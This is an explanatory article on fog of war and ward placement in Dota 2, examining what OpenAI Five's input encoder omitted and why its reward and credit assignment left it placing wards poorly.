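# Exploiting what a game-playing AI cannot see: map vision and ward placement in Dota 2

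## What is hidden in Dota 2, and how do players gain vision?

Dota 2 is a team video game in which each side sees only part of the map. Much of the skill lies in finding opponents and staying out of their sight. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI had trained to play the game, beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. A few days later, OpenAI opened the system to the public in an event called the Arena. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that 29 of the 3,193 teams that played there beat it at least once. Like its human opponents, a trained agent has to act without seeing everything. Opponents who learn what it cannot see, or what it sees but misjudges, can plan around that.

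Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five, Radiant and Dire, defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, from a pool of 117 as of 2019. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes and shoot at approaching enemies, while small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes throughout the game and fight any enemies they meet. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns gold, which buys items, and experience, which strengthens abilities. The forest between the lanes contains camps of neutral creeps and Roshan, a much stronger monster that gives a valuable reward to the team that kills it. A match takes about 45 minutes.

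### Fog of war and line of sight

Every hero, creep and building gives its team vision of the area around it, so when one hero spots an enemy, all five players can see it. Fog of war covers the rest of the map, where players can see the terrain but not the enemies.

Trees and cliffs block sight, so a hero on low ground cannot see an enemy on the ledge above, and a hero who steps behind a line of trees can hide from a pursuer a few paces behind. The game also alternates between day and night, and most units see less far at night. In the 2019 season, all but the outermost towers had a night vision range of only 800 units until Valve's *Introducing two new heroes and the 7.23 gameplay update* raised it to 1,100 that November.

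These distances are in game units. In *WARDS*, Pedrassoli Chitayat, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2020) take 300 units per second as an average hero's speed and 45 seconds as the time to cross the map from the top lane to the bottom lane. At that speed, a hero walking straight at a tower with 800 units of vision reaches it less than three seconds after coming into view.

### Wards and their removal

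Five heroes cannot watch the whole map, so teams place wards. An observer ward is an item that a player plants in the ground. It gives the team vision of the surrounding area for six minutes or until an enemy destroys it. This vision has a radius of 1,600 units, except where trees or cliffs block the view. A hero who walks straight through the middle of that circle stays in view for about eleven seconds. Opponents cannot normally see the ward.

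To remove an observer ward, the opposing team needs a sentry ward, which reveals nearby invisible units and enemy wards. Players call this dewarding. A player guesses where the enemy would want vision, places a sentry ward there, and attacks any ward it reveals. Esports Edition's *Warding and Counter-Warding 101* (2018) notes that high ground usually gives observer wards the best view, so opponents look there first. *Off The Beaten Lane* (2017), a paper on research problems in games of this type, also describes the problem that good spots are predictable.

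OpenAI Five played OG on version 7.21d of the game, which Valve had released in late March 2019. Patch 7.22, which Sportskeeda's *Dota 2 Update* dates to 24 May, a month after the Arena, cut the price of observer and sentry wards from 75 gold to 50. Esports Edition listed sentry wards at 100 gold in June 2018, so their price must have fallen once already. Observer wards became free on 26 November 2019. The recent figures below come from Profilerr and the Dota 2 Wiki, and the 2019 limit on observer stock is Esports Edition's figure from 2018.

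| Rule | April 2019 | Recent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Observer ward: price | 75 gold | free |
| Observer ward: shop stock | at most four | at most four; two at the start, then one every 135 seconds |
| Observer ward: duration and radius | 6 minutes, 1,600 units | the same |
| Sentry ward: price | 75 gold | 50 gold |
| Sentry ward: shop stock | unlimited | at most eight |
| Growth of the reward for destroying an observer ward | 2 gold per minute of play | 4 gold per minute of play |

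The changes made it more profitable to use sentry wards to search for enemy observer wards. Before patch 7.22, destroying an observer ward earned 100 gold plus 2 for each minute of the match, according to Sportskeeda. Twenty minutes in, the reward was 140 gold and a sentry ward cost 75, so a player had to guess the observer ward's location correctly a little more than half the time to break even on gold. After the patch, the reward at twenty minutes was 180 gold and a sentry ward cost 50, so guessing right three times in ten was enough. In November 2019, Valve also added two outposts to the map, which OpenAI Five never played with. Teams can capture these buildings from the tenth minute on, and they show the surrounding area and reveal nearby invisible units.

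### Invisible heroes and smoke

Some heroes can turn invisible, and any hero can buy an item, such as Shadow Blade, that does the same. Enemies need "true sight" to see an invisible hero, because a clear line of sight or an observer ward is not enough. Sentry wards and towers provide true sight, as does the Gem of True Sight, an item that a hero can carry.

A player can use Smoke of Deceit to hide a group of heroes standing together from enemy vision, including wards and true sight. The effect wears off after a short time, or immediately if the group comes close to an enemy hero or tower. Teams use smoke to cross ground that they expect the enemy to have warded, typically on the way to an ambush.

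### Why vision wins games

The most obvious use of vision is to set up and avoid ambushes. A hero alone in a lane usually dies if three opponents arrive together, but survives if the team sees them coming ten seconds earlier. Players also need vision to gather gold safely, because creeps far from the home base are worth killing only if no enemy is on the way to kill the hero. A player who can see all five enemies elsewhere can kill those creeps without hurrying. With vision, players can also see whether an enemy has gained a new item or ability, which can turn a fight that was safe two minutes ago into a losing one.

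Losing a ward near an objective such as a tower or Roshan can still give a team useful information. Esports Edition advises placing a ward outside Roshan's pit and not worrying much if it is destroyed, because its destruction suggests that the other team is about to attack Roshan. Wards have a more immediate effect in open fights. In a guide for Red Bull, the professional player PasoLL advises placing a ward as soon as a fight starts, so that the team can see and target the vulnerable heroes at the back. PasoLL says vision can win such a fight even for the side with fewer heroes.

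A ward's worth is harder to measure. Most statistics count the wards a player placed and destroyed, which *Dispersing the fog of war* (2022) calls measures "of quantity rather than quality". To measure quality, Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues interviewed eight players of the game's highest rank about what makes a ward good and turned the answers into a formula. They applied it to 2,162 professional matches from January to August 2019 and to 2,000 matches between average players.

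The formula starts from the ward's position. A ward earns a position score *O*, scaled from 0 to 2, for the area it actually shows and for covering valuable spots, and loses some of it for overlapping with friendly wards. What happens afterwards multiplies that score:

W = (T + D_c + D_i + D_l) × O × K

Here T is the number of minutes the ward survives, and the three D terms count enemy heroes detected, important new items revealed and new levels revealed. K counts enemy deaths within 45 seconds after a detection and within a set distance of the ward. Taken literally, the formula would give a ward that led to no deaths a score of zero. The lowest scores in the results are 0.14 and 0.17, so the calculation must have treated that case differently.

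Professionals placed their wards better and far more consistently, with an average position score of 1.66 against 1.46 for average players. Their final scores varied much more, however, which the researchers attributed to professionals destroying each other's wards more often. For comparison, the researchers adapted Riot Games' vision score from League of Legends, a similar game, to Dota 2. The two measures were nearly equal at indicating which team won the match, at 69.3% for the new score and 68.3% for Riot's. During play, the gap was wider. In evenly balanced stages of a match, the new score for the wards then standing matched the teams' wealth over the next five minutes at 73%, against 64% for Riot's. In professional matches, there were 10,137 cases of a team's new score jumping by 50 or more, and in 84% of them the team's wealth grew by over 1,000 gold a minute over the next three minutes.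 Sharp changes in Riot's score preceded such growth about 68% of the time.

Some of that 84% is circular, because the formula credits wards with kills, and kills bring gold directly. A team that is already ahead can also place wards deeper in enemy territory, where they detect more. The study is good evidence that well-placed wards are associated with winning, but weaker evidence for any estimate of how much a ward contributes by itself.

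The professional matches yielded 72,913 wards. A neural network was trained on 69,267 of them, with the rest kept for validation and testing. When a ward was placed, the network predicted its final score to within 4.8 points 63.3% of the time. Guesses weighted toward the average were that close 9.2% of the time. A ward's lifetime was the hardest quantity for the networks to predict, at 55.7%, which makes sense because it depends on where the opponents decide to look. *Computer Vision for MOBA Analytics* (2026) later studied the visible area itself, using game footage to recover what each team can see of the other, which is hard to work out from the usual match records.

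### Acting on incomplete information

Dota 2 is an imperfect-information game because players must make choices without knowing everything about the current situation. Chess and Go are perfect-information games, since both players see the whole board. A Dota 2 player can form a belief about the hidden facts, which is a probability distribution over them given everything observed so far. If h stands for the hidden facts and o₁ to oₜ for the observations up to now, the belief is P(h | o₁, …, oₜ).

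Suppose an enemy hero disappears from the middle lane. Based on past games, a player estimates a 40% chance of an ambush in the top lane, a 30% chance of a move to Roshan and a 30% chance of a retreat to the forest. An observer ward on the way to the top lane would reveal a passing hero nine times in ten. If enough time passes and nobody appears, the ambush has a weight of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, against 0.3 for each alternative, so its probability falls to 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%. But if the hero is certain to be using smoke, the ward would show nothing in any of the three cases, so the probability should stay at 40%, and a player who forgets about smoke would wrongly think the top lane is safe.

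An agent such as OpenAI Five chooses actions using a policy, a learned rule that turns the history of observations into probabilities of actions. An observation is the set of numbers the agent receives at one time step, about 16,000 for OpenAI Five. A hand-written program called the encoder produces these numbers from the state of the game. The policy needs the history because an enemy who vanished five seconds ago is still nearby, and the current observation may not show that.

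OpenAI trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a numerical reward for results such as gold, kills and victory, and the training program adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The policy trained through self-play, facing its current self in 80% of games and earlier versions in the other 20%. OpenAI (2018) stressed that the system learned from no human games. It therefore learned what to expect of enemies in the fog by playing against copies of itself.

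### Three kinds of blind spot

The rules hide some facts from any player in a given position, whether human or agent. For example, when five enemy heroes approach under smoke, the player can only infer that they might be there.

Other facts are visible to human players, but the encoder does not pass them to the agent. For example, one hero can rain shrapnel on a patch of ground, which human players see on screen. Until shortly before June 2018, OpenAI Five's observations left these zones out. OpenAI noticed that the agent learned to walk out of them but not to avoid walking in, since it could detect them only by its falling health.

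A fact may also be seen but badly modelled, meaning that it reaches the agent but the agent responds poorly to it. The hero Earthshaker has an ability called Fissure, which raises a long ridge of rock that blocks movement. Berner and colleagues found that their agent had trouble with the geometry of this ability, did worse with Earthshaker in training than with other heroes, and rated the hero low when choosing a team. The label fits less neatly here than in the other two cases, because the agent could have the same trouble if its input described the ridge poorly. Classifying a weakness requires checking whether a human in the same position could see the fact and whether the encoder passes it on in usable form, and watching the agent's mistakes is not enough to establish either.

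Human players routinely exploit each other's ignorance, and this is considered fair. *Off The Beaten Lane* notes that professional teams study particular opponents' ward placements so they can predict them in later games. A human opponent who keeps losing wards on the same cliff will eventually stop placing them there, but a trained policy does not change between games unless its developers load a new version. Many players can therefore try tricks against it over thousands of games and share what works. OpenAI held the Arena partly to find out whether creative play could beat the system consistently. The policy draws its actions at random from its probabilities, so a trick that works once may fail the next time. But the probabilities stay the same, so players can estimate them by repeating the trick.

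## What did OpenAI Five observe, and what was missing from its input?

OpenAI Five received lists of numbers describing the game instead of the picture on the screen, and its developers decided what the lists included. Berner and colleagues used this approach because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power they needed.

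### From the game to the action

Berner and colleagues describe each step of play as a chain:

game state *s* → encoder *E* → observation *o* → policy *π* → action *a*

The agent gets the game state from an interface that Valve built into Dota 2 for bot writers. It can use this interface to look up units and give orders to heroes, but it cannot look up anything in the fog of war.

The developers had to write encoder code for each fact they wanted to include in the input. In an April 2019 question session on Reddit, OpenAI Five team member nadipity wrote that the team was "pretty far from fully utilizing everything" the interface provided. RogueCarpet, another Reddit user, pointed out that the interface lacks some of what human players see. A fact visible to human players can therefore be missing from the input because the interface doesn't provide it or because the encoder has no code for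 it.

The policy is a neural network that receives a new observation every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. It first condenses the observation, which can also lose detail before the information reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. A network diagram from OpenAI (2018), dated 6 August, shows one way this happens. The network computes a set of features for each enemy creep, building and ward, then keeps only the highest value of each feature across the group. Two wards that each score high on a different feature can therefore give the same result as one ward that scores high on both, though training can produce features that make such mix-ups rare.

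### What the numbers contain

At each step, the network received 14,534 numbers and 1,200 categories, such as the type of a unit or the name of an item. The counts below are rounded.

| Part of the input | Values | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 189 unit slots | 8,500 | position, direction, speed, attack strength, health over the last 16 steps |
| Items and abilities of the ten heroes | 2,700 | name, charges, time until the next use |
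| Temporary effects on units | 1,400 | name and remaining duration |
| Further facts about allied heroes | 1,100 | mostly a 14-by-14 grid of passable ground around each hero |
| Minimap of 10 by 10 tiles | 900 | fraction of each tile in view; creeps, wards and enemy heroes in it |
| Nearby map of 8 by 8 cells | 500 | height, passable ground, creeps, area spells |
| Further facts about all ten heroes | 250 | in sight or not, time since last seen, level |
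| Everything else | 400 | the agent's previous action, objects to pick up, clock, Roshan |

Each team has slots for 5 heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier, the creature that carries items from the shop. Neutral creeps have another 15 slots. The encoder fills unused slots with zeros.

The 60 ward slots take up about 3,060 values, nearly a fifth of the input. Most of them probably held zeros most of the time, because a team can buy only a few observer wards and they soon expire. The agent's poor ward placement was not due to a lack of room for wards in the observation.

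The agent received a much rougher picture of the fog than a human player, who sees exactly where it begins. For each minimap tile, the encoder passes on only the fraction that the team can see. A tile is very roughly 1,350 units wide, or four and a half seconds' walk for an average hero. If half of a tile is visible, the agent receives 0.5, with no indication of which half. The nearby map is finer but does not include visibility, so the network would have to infer whether the team can see a particular clump of trees from the terrain and the positions of friendly units.

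For some hidden facts, the developers wrote part of the reasoning into the encoder. Players cannot know exactly when the monster Roshan will return after it dies, so the input gives the earliest and latest possible times, with separate values for "definitely alive" and "definitely dead". For objects lying on the map, the input distinguishes between present, absent and unknown. The encoder does nothing similar for the locations of enemy heroes, which matter far more.

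### Enemy heroes in the fog

When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the encoder keeps sending the last observation of the hero while it was visible, so its position, direction, health and items stay frozen. Two further inputs show that the hero is out of sight and how long ago the team last saw it. The observation omits all other enemy units in the fog. For example, if a sentry ward reveals an enemy ward and then expires, the enemy ward disappears from the input and the agent has to remember it.

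Suppose an enemy hero walks out of sight at 300 units per second. After *t* seconds it may be anywhere within a distance of 300*t*, so the area that could contain it is

A(t) = π(300t)²

After two seconds, the hero could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 600 units and an area of about 1.1 million square units. After ten seconds, the radius is 3,000 units and the area is 28.3 million square units, about three and a half times what an observer ward can show on open ground. The input still contains only one position for the hero. If the hero has walked in a straight line, that position is wrong by 3,000 units, almost twice the radius of a ward's vision.

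A good player would narrow the circle. Cliffs and trees block some routes. If the whole field of view of one of the team's observer wards lies inside the circle, and nobody has appeared there, the player can rule out 8 million square units, leaving about 20 million. If the hero has probably stayed within 45 degrees of its last direction, it is likely to be within a quarter of the circle, an area of 7 million square units. The estimate can also be too small, because a hero with a Town Portal Scroll can teleport to a distant friendly building.

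The input freezes a hidden hero's position but also includes its last speed and direction and the time since it vanished. That is enough to calculate where the hero would be if it had kept walking straight, so the agent may not treat it as standing still. The network would have to learn that calculation from experience, along with how likely the hero is to be in each of the other places it could have gone. The system limits every number to five standard deviations from its average, so if the hero is hidden for long enough, the recorded time since the last sighting stops increasing.

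### When there are more units than slots

If a team can see more units of one kind than the encoder has slots for, the unit list includes only those closest to allied heroes. Jonathan Raiman, another of the developers, confirmed this in nadipity's session: "when the map is crowded, we only see the closest units."

This limit cannot remove an enemy hero from the observation, since each team has five heroes and five slots. It mainly removes creeps, specifically those far from every allied hero, which in practice means creeps in a lane that nobody is defending. The agent would still receive the health of the tower they were attacking. The minimap might also include them in its creep counts, but Berner and colleagues do not specify whether the encoder counts creeps before or after applying the limit. The loss is probably small in most situations, and would matter most when opponents send creeps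 down several lanes at once to draw the defenders apart.

### What the memory could make up for

The policy has a memory, and memory could in principle repair much of this. At its centre is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. If *h* stands for those numbers, each step computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

so the new memory depends on the old memory and the latest observation. OpenAI Five's LSTM had 1,024 units in June 2018, 2,048 in early August and 4,096 from 26 August, and in its final form it accounted for 84% of the network's parameters. Before an enemy hero vanished, it may have spent five seconds walking toward Roshan with two teammates. The frozen observation contains only the final moment of that walk, but the memory could contain the rest.

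The training method made it harder for the network to learn to remember facts for that long. OpenAI trained it on windows of 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Training can directly reinforce storing a fact only if the fact proves useful within the same window. After that, it can still improve how the network uses what is already in memory. The ten seconds in the example cover 75 steps, or nearly five windows. A network that learns to keep facts for two seconds may well keep them for longer, but the training signal does not guarantee it.

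Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, examined what the memory contained. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict later events from the LSTM's numbers alone. The events included destroying a tower, losing one, reaching a part of the map, killing and dying. For events such as the fall of a tower, the decoder's target at step *t* was

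yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, and γ is slightly below 1. The target rises toward 1 as the event approaches. Since the system trained on 34-second slices of a game, many events fell outside the slice. In those cases, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice served as the target for the steps before it.

The decoders could identify the agent's objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In tests on 1,000 self-play games, predictions of the agent's own attacks on buildings were most accurate after about 10,000 versions of the network, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end, at 56,000 versions. The LSTM's numbers therefore contained information about what opponents were going to do, but that information took longer to develop.

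This is encouraging evidence about memory, but it does not settle whether the agent tracked enemies in the fog. The LSTM's numbers also reflect the current observation, so a decoder may predict an attack on a tower because five heroes are already walking toward it. A decoder can also find information that the policy never uses. Predicting the positions of unseen enemies, which the game engine records, would have been a more direct test, but Raiman and colleagues did not train a decoder for that. They reported that some predictions failed because of partial information and unpredictable opponents. In the second game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower and then on another inside the base, and dropped the prediction once an enemy hero arrived to defend.

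### Gaps that players and developers noticed

Memory can't help an agent with a fact that never enters its input, unless the fact has some other effect the agent can observe. OpenAI Five could not see Shrapnel, the hero Sniper's rain of projectiles, but it could observe its own health falling. While Shrapnel was missing from the input, neither side in self-play could see it, so the agent also practised using it against opponents who could not see it.

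It is unclear when OpenAI closed this gap. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote "until recently", which suggests that the developers had just added the zones to the input. OpenAI's diagram from August 2018 lists height, passable ground and creeps for the nearby map, but no spells. In January 2019 the developers improved the observation of area effects, and the final list includes them. But in nadipity's session in April 2019, RogueCarpet described agents walking into Shrapnel and leaving only when they took damage, and attributed this to missing information. A developer posting as suchenzang replied "+1" and said that a team will always forget to integrate some observations.

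Berner and colleagues' final list includes area spells twice, which may explain the conflict. The developers first entered the type of spell as an ordinary number and later as a proper category, but their tools could not remove the old version. When a category is entered as an ordinary number, a network treats spell 12 as similar to spell 13 even if the two do different things. Berner and colleagues considered this input "unlikely to be very important". The agent of April 2019 therefore probably did receive some information about Shrapnel that had once been missing from its input, but used it poorly.

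Earthshaker's Fissure, the ridge of rock whose geometry gave the agent trouble, is even harder to classify. According to RogueCarpet, the agents detected the ridge only when they tried to move and ended up on an unexpected path. If so, it was missing from the input. But the final input has two grids of passable ground, which would show the ridge if the encoder updated them after each Fissure, but not if it took them from the fixed map. Berner and colleagues do not say which it did, and trouble with the geometry fits either.

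The hero Gyrocopter fires a homing missile that opponents can shoot down. OpenAI Five did not do this for some time, and nadipity wrote that the developers took a while to realise that they had not let the agent see or attack the missile. The same list of 189 slots supplies both the units the agent observes and the targets it can attack, so it cannot attack something without a slot, and further training would not have changed that. The agent had learned to leave Shrapnel because walking away was always an available action.

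The agent's input also did not include all the trees at first, so the developers excluded tangoes, a healing item that a hero uses by eating a tree. They trained with tangoes for about a month in early 2019, but returned to an earlier version about a week before the OG match because of other problems. The final list of observations has no separate entry for trees. They may appear as impassable cells in the terrain grids, where they would look the same as any other obstacle. Since trees also block sight, this could make it harder for the agent to learn where a pursued hero is likely to disappear from view.

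### Inputs that arrived late

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and its input changed throughout. The last column of the table below shows how much of the training up to 5 April 2019 was already complete, measured in iterations. This measure is rough because the amount of data per iteration varied.

| Date | Change to the observation | Training already done |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2018 | "cheating" observations removed | 38% |
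| 3 October 2018 | timing of Roshan's return | 59% |
| 19 October 2018 | number of certain items in the shop, including observer wards and smoke | 65% |
| 24 October 2018 | timers for neutral creeps and for runes, which are temporary bonuses that heroes collect | 68% |
| 28 November 2018 | better observation of enemy heroes last seen some time ago | 84% |
| 10 December 2018 | temporary effects on units other than heroes | 88% |
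| 14 December 2018 | line-of-sight information | 89% |
| 23 January 2019 | better observation of area effects | 96% |

Berner and colleagues give no details of the November change, although it concerns the input that matters most for tracking hidden enemies. By then, the agent had learned most of its play with a poorer version of the encoder. In the final list, the closest match to the line-of-sight entry is a count of the creeps and heroes standing in a line between the agent's hero and another hero. This count helps with abilities that hit the first unit in their path and has little to do with the area a team can see, so the entry is easy to misread.

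An input added during training may also influence the agent less than one present from the start. When the developers added an observation, they set its initial effect on the network to zero so that the agent would not suddenly play worse. Training then increased the effect if the input proved useful, but the agent had already learned to play without it. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch with the final inputs, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. The late inputs may partly explain this, but the second agent also had the final network size and a simpler training schedule from the beginning, so the result does not show how much adding inputs late mattered.

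Berner and colleagues do not say what the "cheating" observations, a label they put in quotation marks, were. They may have been trivial, or they may have given the agent information that no human could see. The paper says that the game interface prevents a program from looking into the fog and refers readers to an appendix for an exception, but that appendix does not discuss one. The developers removed these observations four days before the agent played professionals at The International, Dota 2's main tournament, and eight months before the OG match and the Arena, so the agent did not receive them in those games. The versions that played exhibition matches on 5 and 9 August 2018 probably still received them.

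### What the agent saw better than people

OpenAI Five also had advantages in what it observed. A human player sees only one part of the map in detail at a time, and has to move the camera to see another part or click on a hero to check its items. OpenAI Five received everything its encoder covered, for all visible parts of the map, 7.5 times a second. This included exact values for health, distance and attack strength, and an estimate of when each incoming projectile would arrive. Its five copies received almost the same observation, so they didn't need to communicate that an enemy had appeared.

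These advantages matter most in a surprise attack. The agent reacted to something new in 217 milliseconds on average, against about 250 for a person in a laboratory. According to nadipity, the larger difference was that the agent was never surprised. When both expected an event, such as the appearance of a rune, the human was almost always faster. The agent did much better when an enemy jumped out of the fog, because a human first has to notice the attack. Opponents therefore gained little from suddenness alone. To benefit from the fog, they had to put the agent in a poor position before it saw them, for example with its heroes in the wrong part of the map.

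OpenAI at first described the input as complete, but later acknowledged gaps. In June 2018, it described 20,000 numbers "representing all information a human is allowed to access", though the same post mentioned that Shrapnel had until recently been missing from the input. The agent's game did not include wards at that point. In their later account, Berner and colleagues acknowledged that the encoder left out "small pieces of information which humans can gain access to". The number of values had fallen to about 16,000 even though the developers had added many observations, so the size of the input is a poor guide to how complete it is.

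Berner and colleagues did not believe that these differences greatly distorted the comparison with human players. This is plausible for ordinary matches, since the agent's complete and instant view of everything else could easily outweigh a few missing facts. It is less reassuring when opponents know what information the agent lacks, because they can pick a hero whose ability the agent handles badly and use that ability at every opportunity.

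## Why did OpenAI Five place its wards badly?

OpenAI Five received the position of every ward it could see, but it often placed its own wards where they revealed little, so it missed enemy movements that better-placed wards would have shown. OpenAI's developers knew about the weakness by August 2018, but in April 2019 they still had only theories about its cause.

### How warding entered the system

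When OpenAI presented OpenAI Five on 25 June 2018, its games excluded wards and the monster Roshan. OpenAI called both "central components of professional-level play" and planned to add them as soon as possible. Two days later Irpan (2018), an outside researcher, predicted that the developers would have to train the policy from scratch to teach it warding, and that a "crazy bug of some sort" would hurt learning until they fixed it. Irpan allowed that building on the existing agent might avoid the restart.

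OpenAI used a method it called surgery to change a trained network's inputs, outputs or size without losing its skill. In July, OpenAI lifted the ban on wards and said the agent had learned many new skills "simply by integrating new features and randomizations". Many commenters had expected these additions to take another year.

The first version of the ward action had a design fault, because it shared a network output with movement. Whether the agent chose to move or to place a ward, this output picked the target point on a grid. OpenAI (2018) noticed that the agent often dropped wards "seemingly in the direction it was trying to go", and suspected that the output had devoted its capacity mainly to movement. Suppose a hero is walking northeast to attack a tower. The shared output tends to pick points to the northeast, so a ward placed then also lands to the northeast, even if a cliff to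 the west would give a better view.

The developers used surgery to split the output into two copies, one for movement and one for wards. Both copies started with the same parameters, so the split did not itself change the agent's behavior. The ward copy could learn something different only through further training, and only from steps where the agent placed a ward, because the training program ignores any output that the chosen action does not use.

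In the final system that Berner and colleagues describe, the ward output picks a whole number from −4 to +4 in each of two directions, which gives a 9-by-9 grid of 81 points around the hero. The output cannot select a distant place on the map, so to ward a cliff ten seconds' walk away, the agent must first make about 75 decisions to get there. Much of the skill of warding therefore lies in movement, and the separate output could improve only the final placement.

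The split did not solve the problem. The agent probably already had the separate output when it won the public match of 5 August 2018. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported that it still often placed wards "in awkward spots that weren't useful in the situation", and that OpenAI knew this. Later that month the agent lost to the professional team paiN at The International. Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) listed "warding in the wrong positions" among its mistakes, along with poor item choices and too few ambushes.

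### A script bought the wards and the policy placed them

The policy controlled only part of the process, even in the version that beat OG.

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which heroes buy wards | a script, using the network's forecast of how the heroes will rank in wealth at the end |
| When to buy another ward | a script |
| How the ward gets from the shop to the hero | a script that controls the courier |
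| Which items the hero keeps ready for use | a script |
| When and where to place the ward | the policy |

The first rule copies human teams, which usually leave warding to their poorest heroes. The script also kept a fixed set of consumable items in stock, replacing each one the agent used, until a certain point in the game, when it stopped buying them. If this rule covered wards, as nadipity's account of the script suggests, the agent received no new wards late in the game, even when it could see little of the map.

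The policy also could not refuse a ward. A hero has six slots for items it can use, and a backpack for up to three more that it cannot use while they are there. When a ward arrived, the policy had to either carry it, which used up a slot, or place it. If the policy placed it, the script bought another.

### What the developers thought was happening

In nadipity's question session, a user asked why the agent sometimes placed four wards on the same spot. Susan Zhang, the developer posting as suchenzang, answered that the team's theory was that the agent dropped wards to keep slots free for more valuable items. Zhang added that the agent had learned this behaviour, so the team could "only theorize" about the reason. nadipity described a similar habit. When the courier brought an item a hero did not want, the hero often used it at once, especially if its slots were full and an item it did want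 was in the backpack.

Placing four wards on one spot is a wasteful way to gain vision. If they were observer wards, they cost 300 gold in total at the prices of the time and showed the same area as one ward. A single enemy sentry ward could reveal all four, and destroying them twenty minutes into the game would earn the enemy 560 gold. But the behaviour makes sense as a way to clear an inventory slot, because wards of the same kind share a slot, which stays occupied until the hero has placed the last one.

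Anyone could test this theory on the replays OpenAI published. If the theory is right, the agent should have placed most of its wards when its item slots were full and another item was arriving. The wards it placed when it had free slots should have been in better positions. Berner and colleagues do not report such a test.

Losing control of the backpack may have made the agent's shortage of slots worse. The developers had trained a version in which the policy, rather than a script, moved items between the backpack and the usable slots. According to Zhang, it learned to do this reasonably well, though no better than the script. Before the OG match, unstable training forced the team to return to an earlier version that lacked this ability. An agent that controlled its backpack could have stored unwanted wards there instead of planting them.

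Przemysław Dębiak, who posted as FakePsyho, was less sure of the cause. Dębiak called warding "one of those weird mysteries" and was "pretty sure" that it had been much better at the match in August 2018. When a user asked what had been unexpectedly hard for the agent to learn, Dębiak first listed warding, which was "way worse than expected", then moving items between slots, switching the modes of an item called Power Treads, and choosing which of two enemy buildings to destroy first. Dębiak thought developers' mistakes probably explained some of these problems. Three of the four involve handling items, so the trouble may not have been specific to vision.

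### No reward for vision

The policy learned from a reward that the developers designed from their knowledge of the game. A win added 5 points and a death subtracted 1. Each unit of gold added 0.006, and destroying a tower added between 2.25 and 4.5. Berner and colleagues' list of rewards has no entry for placing a ward, spotting an enemy or seeing more of the map.

Wards affected the reward through gold, but this favoured the side that destroyed them. At twenty minutes, the 140 gold for destroying an observer ward gave the enemy 0.84 points, before an adjustment that shrank rewards as the game went on. The training program subtracted the enemy's average reward from each hero's own, so the team that had placed the ward lost what the enemy gained. Placing a ward could increase a team's reward only if the ward later helped it to win fights, avoid deaths or collect gold. Wasting wards did not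 directly reduce the reward, because the agent kept its reward for earning gold even after the script had spent the gold.

A developer of OpenAI Five discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the change left the detailed reward about the same. Training could have missed better warding for the same reason, if better warding helped the agent win but added little to its gold, kills and towers along the way.

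The missing reward cannot be the whole explanation, because the system learned other useful habits that nobody rewarded. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of friendly creeps to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy's creeps in a safer place. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this to an earlier one-against-one agent, but a later two-against-two agent, left training over a holiday, learned it without that reward. In another experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It reached a skill rating of 155, while a hand-written program that could defeat beginners rated about 105. However, creep blocking helps the hero soon after it is done, while a ward often does not help so quickly.

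### A payoff minutes later

An observer ward lasts six minutes and may reveal an ambush at any point in that time or not at all. The agent therefore has to connect the ward's placement with a result that may come more than a thousand decisions later. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

The training program counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. It multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Berner and colleagues describe the setting by its horizon *H*, where *T* is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds:

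H = T / (1 − γ)

With a horizon of 360 seconds, the discount factor γ is about 0.99963. Three minutes contain 1,350 steps, so a reward that arrives three minutes after a ward is placed keeps about 61% of its weight (γ¹³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). OpenAI Five's horizon ranged from 60 to 840 seconds. The second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch reached a horizon of 360 seconds.

| Horizon | Weight of a reward after 3 minutes | After 6 minutes |
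|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5% | 0.2% |
| 180 seconds | 37% | 14% |
| 360 seconds | 61% | 37% |
| 840 seconds | 81% | 65% |

With the longer horizons, then, the discount alone would not have stopped the agent from learning to ward. The larger difficulty lies in how the program gives credit to individual actions. Alongside its actions, the network produces a value *V*, its prediction of the discounted reward still to come. After each step, the program calculates how much better things went than predicted:

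δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here *r* is the reward at that step. The credit for an action is a weighted sum of these surprises from that step onward:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

OpenAI set λ to 0.95. This makes the credit less noisy, because it depends less on everything else that happens later in the game. But it also means that a reward's direct weight falls to 2% after ten seconds. After 1,350 steps it is

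(0.99963 × 0.95)¹³⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹

or about 10 to the minus 30. In practice it was zero, because the system cut games into segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, and calculated the credit within each segment.

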